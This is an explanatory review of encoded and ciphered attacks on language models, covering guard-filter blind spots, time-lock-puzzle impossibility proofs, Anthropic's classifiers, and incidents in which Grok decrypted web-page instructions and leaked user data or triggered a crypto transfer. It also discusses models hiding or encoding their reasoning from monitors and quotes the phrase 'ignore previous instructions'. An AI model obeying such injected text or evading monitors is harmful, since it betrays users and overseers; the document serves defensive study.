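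When OpenAI published the method, commentators could reasonably assume that a model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* took this view because models of the time could not think as well without writing their reasoning out. The assumption is less safe for GPT-6 Astra, which can combine several facts without writing anything. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

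A readable chain of thought serves two purposes here, and one can fail without the other. It can show an outside monitor what the model is doing, and it can put the decoded request into the model's context, which is all the model's own refusal requires. A model could restate a request faithfully and refuse it while hiding something else. It could also write reasoning that looks open but never mentions the plaintext, which would deprive both the monitor and the model's safety training of the text they rely on.

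Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a plainly harmful request. Some reasoning models assume that the user is a security tester, or that the question is hypothetical, and then help on that basis. Decoding the request correctly does not prevent this, because the model makes the mistake after decoding.

*ACTR* (2026), a study of reasoning models in several languages, describes cases where a model's reasoning is safety-oriented but its final response is inconsistent with that reasoning. It treats the step from reasoning to response as a separate point of failure and looks for the neurons responsible.

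The language of the reasoning may also matter. A model that reasons in the user's language has to apply its safety training in that language too. If it learned to reason about safety only in English, its training does not match the task of doing so in Thai. Al Sahili offers this mismatch as an interpretation of why translating the example reasoning helped in the small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and adds that training on the same safety logic in several languages may also make a model less dependent on English phrasing. A model that always reasoned in English would avoid the mismatch, provided it translated the request well.

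Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that visible safety reasoning can itself leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides what to refuse. Their method trains the effect of the reasoning into the model's weights, so it can reach a safe conclusion in a single forward pass. They report a 43% lower attack success rate than strong baselines.

For encoded requests, this solution removes the readable plaintext. The model would have to decode the request and judge it in the same pass, as earlier models did when they failed. Keeping the reasoning but hiding it from users, as OpenAI did with o1, avoids most of the leakage and still gives the model the plaintext to judge.

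### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a stronger model can be much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, and refuses fewer harmless requests.

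These results are evidence against the idea that exposure always rises with ability. They do not show that greater ability makes models safer, because OpenAI attributes the higher refusal rate to new training techniques. The 91.5% is also an overall rate for a set of cyber jailbreaks, so a model could reach it by refusing almost every attack in readable English and doing much worse on a small number of ciphers.

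OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same limitation is almost unavoidable when testing encodings, because a developer can test only a small fraction of the possible transformations.

One of Anthropic's system cards considers a different use of encoding, in which a model might disguise its own reasoning. It has a section on ruling out encoded content in the model's extended thinking, under the heading of abilities that could help a model evade safeguards. The test is also relevant to encoded requests, because if a model reasoned in encoded text, neither the model nor a monitor would have any plain text to check.

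Outside evaluators sometimes separate the relevant results more clearly. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), led by researchers at Fudan University, scores models separately on standard benchmarks, adversarial attacks, multilingual safety and regulatory compliance. On the standard benchmarks, GPT-5.2 averaged 91.59% safe responses and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%. Their developers have since replaced both models, and standard benchmarks mostly show how a model handles undisguised requests.

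To show whether a model falls in the vulnerable range, its developer would need to publish the model's comprehension rate and harm gap for each encoding and language. The developer would also need to repeat the tests at each reasoning setting customers can choose, including reasoning off, if the model allows it.

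## Filters that cannot read what the model can read

A guard filter has to check every message, so developers usually build it from a much smaller model than the one it protects. This saves money and keeps replies fast, but a small filter can decode fewer kinds of text. If a harmful request arrives in a format that only the main model can decode, the filter finds nothing to block and passes it on.

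*Unread or Unenforced?* measured this gap in two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 (about 8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (about 7 billion). In plain text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked 99. The researchers then rewrote the requests in twelve encodings and ciphers, including Base64, Morse code and ROT13. Llama Guard 3 blocked at most 2 of 100 in any format, and WildGuard blocked none.

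The guards probably could not decode the text. They return only a verdict, so the researchers tested whether the general-purpose models they were built on could decode it. Llama-3.1-8B recovered no messages in 12 of the study's 19 formats, and Mistral 7B recovered none in 14. But the small commercial models that Tailor and colleagues tested could read nearly every Base64 message.

Better reading would not fix every failure. When the researchers put invisible characters between the letters of harmful requests, the guards still blocked most of them. But for about 8% of requests with Llama Guard 3 and 7% with WildGuard, a probe detected harm in the guard's activations even though the guard labeled the request "safe".

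The problem extends beyond these two guards. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, found these models vulnerable to requests in Base64 and the Caesar cipher. Some of the 18 also blocked large amounts of safe text.

### The same filter with the plaintext

Testing a filter on both the disguised and original versions of the same requests shows how much the disguise reduces blocking. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) disguised 100 requests as program code or formal logic and placed WildGuard in front of two open models. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the disguised requests and 98 of the originals.

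The models themselves refused another 34 to 44 of the disguised requests. If only the total number of refusals were reported, all of them would be attributed to the filter, although the filter produced fewer than half. The researchers could separate the two because WildGuard always refused with the same sentence.

They also found that evaluations can accidentally give a defence the plaintext. Some test software stores each request in a single field, so the defence may receive the benchmark's original question, when in deployment it would receive only the disguised version. Correcting this reduced one defence's largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3.

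A filter can also miss a request because it never receives it. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as ordinary text, but none when Zhang and colleagues sent them as pictures of that text. A guard that accepts images blocked 99 whether they were sent as text or as pictures. On a model that often answered such requests, this guard reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 2%, while text-only guards made almost no difference.

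Speed is a harder constraint. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), filters must decide quickly from a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers confirmed this gap in deployed chatbots in 2025. Two groups of theorists have asked whether any filter could close the gap completely.

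### Replies with a secret meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. They define such a filter as a function f, where P is the set of permitted texts:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise a permitted replacement x′, such as a refusal

The key definition is invariance. If a text x is forbidden and g is a reversible transformation, then g(x) must also be forbidden when the recipient knows how to reverse g. For example, suppose a chatbot must not reveal that a surprise party is in the park. It must not write "cnex" to a guest who knows ROT13 either, because that guest can decode it to "park".

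The theorem also assumes that the model can apply any transformation the user describes. If the filter cannot identify the transformation the user has in mind, the only filters that satisfy the definition are the one that permits everything and the one that permits nothing.

Suppose "park" is forbidden and "cafe" is permitted. One reversible rule swaps these two words and leaves all others unchanged. If the user and the model are using this rule, "cafe" means "park", so the filter must forbid "cafe" too. The same argument applies to any permitted text, because some reversible rule swaps it with a forbidden one, so a filter that forbids one text must forbid them all.

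This result concerns what a filter can guarantee when it checks only the output. The rule in the example is also odd, because nobody could write it without already knowing that "park" was a possible answer. A user who wants to learn something new needs a rule that works on unknown text, such as a cipher, and the encoded output will often look unusual. The user also has to tell the model the rule, and if they do so in the conversation, a filter that reads the request can find it.

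Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs a filter permits, and that models may make mistakes when applying a transformation. A model with a code interpreter can avoid many of these mistakes, so it is more realistic to assume that systems with tools will apply transformations correctly.

The theorem does not cover requests, so the researchers rely on Rice's theorem for those. It shows that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. It is relevant because a request may contain a program that the model has to run to find out what the user wants. But Rice's theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory, and real requests and computers are finite. The theorem therefore suggests that checking programs will be difficult, but it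 does not prove that a filter for real requests is impossible.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. A system could also return only pre-approved answers, which would prevent secret meanings that nobody had planned for but make a chatbot much less useful.

### Requests locked in a puzzle

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that check requests. The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 to send messages to the future. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computing. Each step of the computation depends on the result of the previous step, so extra computers do not speed it up.

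The best-known version uses repeated squaring:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. To find the solution, a computer starts with r, squares it, keeps the remainder, and repeats this t times. The person who made the puzzle knows p and q and can take a shortcut:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then solution = r^e mod n

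For example, let p = 5 and q = 11, so that n = 55, and let r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The shortcut divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 40 and keeps the remainder, 24. The solution is therefore 2^24 mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut saves little with numbers this small. But if the primes have hundreds of digits and t is a billion, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion squarings in a row.

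The security of these puzzles rests on the unproven assumption that there is no faster method for people who don't know the primes. A large quantum computer could break this version, but cryptographers have built others from a problem that may resist quantum computers.

Ball and colleagues start with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, such as a small language model that writes them. They prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, there is a specially built model and a second source of prompts to which it gives harmful answers, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

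In the proof, an adversary hides a message in the choices a language model makes when it writes a prompt. The model uses random bits to choose among likely words, and the researchers designed a sampling method that lets someone who knows the model recover those bits exactly from the finished text. The adversary replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and a request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone who has not solved the puzzle, these bits look random, so the text looks like an ordinary prompt.

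The specially built model recovers the bits, spends the required time solving the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A much faster filter runs out of time before it can solve the puzzle. Its results must therefore satisfy this inequality, where δ is a very small number:

share of hidden requests blocked ≤ share of innocent prompts blocked + δ

A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts can block hardly more than 1% of the hidden requests, so its harm gap is close to zero. To catch all the hidden requests, it would have to block nearly every prompt.

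Rewriting prompts before they reach the model does not always help. Ball and colleagues show that if the hidden bits can survive the filter's edits, as a robust watermark would, the model can still recover the request. They also prove versions of the theorem for filters that are more powerful than the model, but in those versions the model cooperates with the attacker by using a secret key.

### What the proofs leave open

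The theorem about puzzles shows that fast filters fail for at least one possible model, but not that any particular chatbot is such a model. The model in the proof automatically searches the wording of every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot would need instructions to do the same, and a filter could look for those instructions.

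They argue that contrived attacks should still worry developers because some have later become real. Their example is a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people once considered a theoretical oddity. In 2016, an attacker used it to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it does not show how many real attacks a filter will miss.

The main theorem also does not apply to a filter that is about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter unhelpful, because a developer could use it in place of the model if they trusted it, and would have to worry about aligning it too if they didn't. But a developer may have good reason to trust a large classifier more than a general chatbot, because the classifier can only allow or block text. The main obstacle is the cost of running two large models for every message.

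A separate theorem about filters that check answers holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model, but only in a setting where judging harm is itself extremely difficult. The proof hides the harmful meaning in a puzzle that would take the model or the filter far too long to solve. A theoretical "harmfulness oracle", which represents the answer's effects in the world, decides whether the answer is harmful. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, the oracle has to be separate from the filter, because anything that could compute its verdict would be a filter. This setting is very different from a request for an answer in Base64, which the user can decode immediately.

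Quanta Magazine concludes that there will apparently always be a way past developers' protections. This is a reasonable warning against relying on one fast filter for a guarantee, but the theorem does not rule out a filter that stops nearly every attack people actually try. It also does not cover filters with access to the model's internal activations. NIST describes a related proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt, and recommends continuing to monitor systems and update their protections.

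### Decoding before checking

The simplest way to achieve the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues proposed is to decode well-known formats with ordinary software before the filter checks the text. Yang, Fu and colleagues built such a system in *DecipherGuard* (2025) with the Australian toll-road company Transurban, which wanted to protect customer-service chatbots without sending private messages to an outside provider.

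DecipherGuard first tries to decode a message as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise it tries the possible Caesar cipher shifts and looks for a result that a language detector recognizes as English. Llama Guard 3 then judges the decoded text. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on jailbreak examples.

They tested the system on ten kinds of jailbreak made from 1,879 harmful requests, keeping 80% of the examples for testing. The table shows the share each system blocked.

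| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten kinds of jailbreak | 57.65% | 94.05% |

These gains combine the effects of decoding and fine-tuning. Decoding alone raised the overall rate from 57.65% to 76.23%. If decoding didn't affect the other seven kinds of jailbreak, it raised the rate on the three in the table by an average of about 62 percentage points. The full system gained 73 points on those three, so decoding could explain most of the improvement.

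Fine-tuning without decoding raised the overall rate further, to 92.31%, but this result is harder to interpret. The training examples were all harmful, and many were in Base64, Zulu or the Caesar cipher. A filter could do well on the test by learning that anything in these formats is harmful. The test requests also came from the same 1,879 originals as the training data, so the same requests may have appeared in training in another form.

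DecipherGuard wrongly blocked 1.12% of 2,000 safe prompts, compared with 0.13% for Llama Guard 3. All of these prompts were in plain English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the false alarm rate could differ for harmless encoded or foreign-language text, which they leave to future work. They also did not measure how much time decoding adds.

Decoding software has to detect whether text is encoded. The word "cats", for example, is valid Base64, but it decodes to three bytes that are not valid text in UTF-8, the usual standard for storing characters, so a decoder can reject it. Short strings, mixtures of plain and encoded text, and several layers of encoding make the decision harder. Software with a fixed set of decoders also cannot decode an invented cipher.

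### Detecting unusual text

A filter can also look for signs of encoding without recovering the message. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, do this by counting characters per token. The count is lower for encoded text, which tokenizers split into short fragments:

characters per token = number of characters in the prompt / number of tokens

In one example, a 613-character English passage used 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. Encoded with a Caesar cipher, the passage was still 613 characters long but used 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any text with fewer characters per token than a threshold, which ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 across the study's four tokenizers.

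The researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts and rewrote each one with five transformations, including Base64, reversed text and leetspeak. The filter distinguished the original prompts from the rewritten ones with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. The filter adds almost no computation, because a language model has to split its input into tokens anyway. It can also check a prompt a few tokens at a time to find an encoded passage inside ordinary text.

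However, this accuracy is for detecting encoded text, whether or not it is harmful. The rewritten prompts came from ordinary collections, such as questions about science and a computer game, and each one the filter flagged counted as correct. If a developer used the filter to block prompts, it would treat a student asking about a Base64 string the same as someone hiding a harmful request.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 10,000 prompts containing encoded text, and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that flags 99% of encoded text would catch 99 harmful prompts and 9,801 harmless ones. The filter may therefore be more useful for deciding which prompts to decode or check more carefully than for deciding which to block.

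The filter could also misclassify ordinary text in languages other than English as a cipher. Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second test that uses the older GPT-2 tokenizer to recognize these scripts. This test would not identify Zulu or Arabizi, which use Latin letters. Tokenizers may also split Zulu and Arabizi words into short pieces, but the study did not measure how often the filter would misclassify such text.

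An older method measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. This takes more computing and was much less accurate in the DecipherGuard study. A perplexity filter caught only 28.67% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 26.75% of the safe English prompts, although the researchers report setting its threshold to keep false alarms within 1%. A code made of ordinary words can get past both methods because its spelling is normal.

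### Checking replies as they are written

A filter that cannot read a request may still catch it by checking the reply. If the main model decodes the request and answers in plain English, the filter can check the answer without decoding the cipher. This is why Llama Guard did much better in the experiments by Maskey and colleagues when it was given the replies as well as the requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that Anthropic trained to detect dangerous information about weapons. One checks the user's request. The other estimates, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate gets too high. Users can therefore still see the reply as it is generated.

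The name comes from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which the researchers call a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate training examples. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known jailbreaks to them. They also train the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise a reply so that nobody can understand it without seeing the request. This addresses the weakness in the proof by Glukhov and colleagues, because the user has to give the model the secret rule somewhere.

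Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get an early version to answer ten questions about dangerous weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They tried encodings among other methods, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In the most successful reports, participants mostly used harmless-sounding paraphrases or elicited very long replies that scored well with the automatic grader. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for public use.

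A later version of the classifiers was much more practical. In automated tests on chemical weapons, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The tests included 5,681 attempts that used methods missing from the training data. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Larger classifiers did better and lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. Adding more kinds of transformation to the training data also generally helped. Both results fit the argument for safety-capability parity, although larger classifiers may also be better at judging harm in plain text.

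### Exchange classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further tests of the older design. Users could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, such as computer code, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model replace important words with innocent ones, so that the reply seemed harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. A reply about "food flavourings", for example, means something different if the user has redefined that phrase.

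Such disguises can make the model less capable, as work on the jailbreak tax would predict. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but two of the disguises reduced this to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between these two scores worried the researchers, because an attacker might find another disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then keeps checking the reply in that context. It can detect that the model is putting scattered pieces together, or use the user's definitions to interpret a disguised answer. This makes the secret rule much less useful to an attacker, provided the classifier can apply it.

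Running a good exchange classifier on every conversation increased the compute used by the safeguards by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the added compute by screening all conversations with a smaller classifier and sending only suspicious ones to the better classifier. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because it does not block anything by itself.

In the final system, the cheap classifier is a linear probe that reads the main model's own activations:

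probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

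The probe also avoids the puzzle theorem's assumption that a filter sits outside the model and sees only the text of the request. If the main model decodes a message, the probe may be able to use the result, as in the cipher experiments by He and colleagues. Signs of harm may appear late, which the Anthropic system partly addresses by checking throughout the reply.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

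final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
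| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly needs less computation, but the evidence that it protects better is weaker. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* says the final system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested. At the old system's rate, however, testers would find only about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average. If the attempts were independent, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no better. The groups of testers also had different incentives and questions, and the systems protected different models.

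No participant found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. But experts working outside the bounty program found such methods for the two-stage system without a probe. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, so the system still made an attack much harder.

### False alarms on harmless encoded text

Anthropic reports no separate refusal rate for harmless encoded text. Sharma and colleagues tested ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals across a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests show that the systems rarely interrupt most users, but they don't show how often the systems refuse harmless requests for help with a cipher.

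A low overall refusal rate could hide a high rate for conversations that contain harmless encoded text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 contains such text and the system blocks half of these. If it blocked nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be 0.05%, the same as the final system's. There is no evidence that Anthropic's system blocks anywhere near half of these conversations, and its narrow focus on weapons makes this unlikely. But its predecessor's input classifier was trained to block attempts at coded communication, so developers should test directly whether harmless encoded text gets blocked.

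*Unread or Unenforced?* included matched harmless requests in every format. When requests were written in look-alike letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 of 100 harmful requests and 39 of 100 harmless ones, up from 23 harmless ones in plain text. WildGuard blocked 75 harmful requests and 23 harmless ones, down from 45 harmless ones in plain text. The encoding apparently made WildGuard less likely to block either kind of request.

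Detectors sometimes flag harmless encoded material. *SkillGate* (2026) tests a detector for malicious instruction files that coding agents load. The detector wrongly flagged an average of 17 of 1,500 harmless files, or 1.13%. About 13 of the 17 were less severe warnings, mostly for Base64 in code examples and software documentation. The overall rate does not show how often the detector flags harmless files that contain Base64, which is the figure that matters to programmers who use Base64.

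A better test would measure the filter's harm gap on encoded text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) suits this test because its categories pair each harmful example with a harmless one. For Base64, the harmless example is a request to decode a message that turns out to be "Hello World".

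## Encoded instructions in web pages and documents

An assistant that browses the web or reads email receives text from strangers. Prompt injection happens when such text contains instructions and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In the attacks covered so far, the user usually wanted something the model should refuse. In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the harm is an unwanted action or a leak of private data. The instruction may be harmless in other circumstances. For example, "Forward this file to Anna" is a normal request from the file's owner but could be theft if it comes from a stranger's web page.

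*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to applications that combine the developer's instructions and outside text into a single natural-language input, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of them. Many of the instructions came from site owners who wanted to disrupt or identify AI crawlers, or to protect their content. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was at most 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

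The researchers found these instructions by searching for 3,963 known phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". An encoded instruction would not match any of them, so the count gives almost no information about how common encoded injections are.

### How decoded text gains trust

Text from a web page or document reaches the model as data. If the text is encoded and the model decodes it, the plaintext appears in text the model itself writes or in the output of a program it has just run. The model normally finds its own results in those places, so it may treat the plaintext as its own result, even though an outside party wrote it.

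Writing out the plaintext often helps a model refuse a harmful request, but it helps much less with encoded instructions in web pages and documents. An instruction to forward a file looks harmless even after decoding, so the model has to track its source.

Tools that run code also let an assistant decode more kinds of text. No model can undo modern encryption unaided, but a short program with the key can do it almost instantly. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured the effect of a code-running tool using harmless instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an instruction, in invisible characters, to reply with a different word. The table gives the share of replies that contained only the hidden answer.

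| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page because three of the four versions of the test put hints in the system prompt, which a web page's author cannot normally edit. All three hints stated that hidden text was present, and two also explained how to decode it. Without hints, models with the tool followed the hidden instruction 0% to 11% of the time, and models without the tool did so at most 1.1% of the time.

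Graves also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 followed hidden instructions more often when they used the stock wording of an attack (59.6%, against 43.7% for neutral wording). Hints could explain the difference, because the attack wording always came with full decoding rules, while the neutral average includes prompts with few or no hints. The result for Claude Opus 4 is more convincing. It followed instructions with the attack wording less often than those with neutral wording (23.9%, against 32.0%) despite the fuller hints, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it to resist such phrases.

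### The Grok and Gemini disclosure

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI showed that encrypted text on a web page could make Grok, xAI's public assistant, leak its user's data (*Zero-click Grok data theft*, 2026). SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) names the researcher as Rony Utevsky.

The user only had to ask Grok to summarize a page. Grok decrypted text from the page with its code tool, followed the instructions it found, and sent private information to an outside server without warning the user or asking for confirmation. The information included the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, and everything the user had typed in that conversation.

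Adversa AI reported the leak to xAI on June 3, 2026. Adversa AI says xAI acknowledged the report but gave no specifics or date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on August 4 and 10. Adversa AI could still reproduce the leak on August 19 and published its findings the next day, without the working attack text. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication.

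Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes a researcher who had already reported several prompt injection problems, including data leaks, to xAI in 2024. After weeks of questions, xAI closed all of the reports as "Informational".

The Gemini case was a jailbreak. The user typed the encrypted text into the chat, and Google's assistant produced content it normally refuses. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) explains that Adversa AI could not report the jailbreak to Google because the company's disclosure program excludes jailbreaks. The attack worked much less often by August. Adversa AI does not know whether Google changed its filters, the model or both.

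Adversa AI published no success rates for either assistant, so its findings show that the attacks worked but not how reliably. It also sells a product for protecting AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its explanation, that the models trusted the decrypted text because their own code had produced it, fits the results. But it did not compare the same instructions in encrypted and plain form, so the encryption may have mattered mainly because it hid the instructions from filters.

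### A Morse code message that moved money

Three months earlier, a much simpler code had led to a real financial loss. On May 4, 2026, someone posted a message in Morse code on the social network X and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot, an automated service that makes cryptocurrency transfers. In response, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account to a stranger.

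CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the value of the transferred funds at about $155,000 to $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives nearly the same range. The original post has disappeared, so CryptoSlate reconstructed the sequence of events from other posts and the public record of the transfer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes most of the steps as reported or alleged.

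Translating Morse code is a reasonable task for an assistant, and Grok did not need to break any rule about harmful content to do it. The failure came at the next step, when Bankrbot treated Grok's translation of a stranger's message as an order from the wallet's owner.

According to a Bankr developer, an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of chain, but the team left that protection out when it rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed users to existing controls, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on replies posted on X. The developer said 80% of the funds had come back and the company would discuss the rest with the token's community.

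### Keeping the trust level of the source

A system can prevent this confusion by recording where each piece of text came from and keeping that record when a model changes the text. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and they developed it decades before language models. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent security, finds that recent defences increasingly take this approach. In its simplest form, every piece of data has a trust level of 1 (trusted) or 0 (untrusted), and anything derived from several pieces gets the lowest level among them:

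trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …)

Suppose a user asks an assistant to decode the ROT13 string "png" from a web page. The user's request has trust level 1 and the string has trust level 0, so the decoded word "cat" has trust level min(1, 0) = 0. The assistant can show the word to the user, but if only trusted text may determine who receives an email, the system will block an email whose recipient depends on that word. Girrens and Wang (2026) make the same point about summaries in *SPA*, where they say that a model cannot "launder" an attacker's text into something more trusted by processing it.

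An ordinary program checks these levels without needing to understand the text. Base64, Zulu, encrypted text and plain English from the same page all get the same level. A guard filter usually misses a harmful instruction it cannot decode. The levels also cover attacks that contain no instruction, such as a fake invoice with the attacker's bank account number, which has no harmful wording for a filter to detect.

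Private data needs a second label that lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of label in a Microsoft system called FIDES. The system can let an agent send data if only trusted text led to the decision, or if every recipient may already read the data. Grok's leak would meet neither condition, because a stranger's page prompted it and the data was private to the user.

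These rules assume that the user is trustworthy, so they would not have stopped the Gemini jailbreak, in which the user supplied the encrypted text. Safety training and filters still have to handle that case. The rules also depend on correct labels. Bankrbot would have been safe only if it had given Grok's reply the same trust level as the stranger's post, so the label has to be passed along with the text from one company's system to another's.

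### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Labels protect the user only if the system acts on them. With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the material contains injected instructions. When the checks were turned off, attacks succeeded against FIDES and every other design that Costa and colleagues tested. AgentDojo's attacks are in ordinary language, so the benchmark does not test encoded instructions directly. The result should still apply to them if every decoding tool copies its input's label to its output, because the checks are based on the labels rather than the text.

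One way to apply the checks is to reduce an agent's privileges when it reads untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes reducing them to those of the data's source. An agent that has opened a stranger's web page could then do only what the stranger could do.

Girrens and Wang instead have a model write a complete plan before it receives any outside text. A second model, which cannot use tools, then extracts information from pages and emails, and nothing in them can add a step to the plan. This design alone kept the attack success rate to 0.4% on AgentDojo. Adding trust labels cut the rate to zero in 949 attempts, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53% to 29%.

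The labels stopped the four attacks that had succeeded without them, but the system also rejected about half of all runs, typically because a legitimate task required it to act on outside information. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants it to use the account number on the invoice. Rejecting that many runs is a serious drawback when the benefit is stopping four attacks. The labels may be more useful against attacks that the benchmark barely tests, such as a false account number that an agent stores on Monday and uses for a payment on Tuesday.

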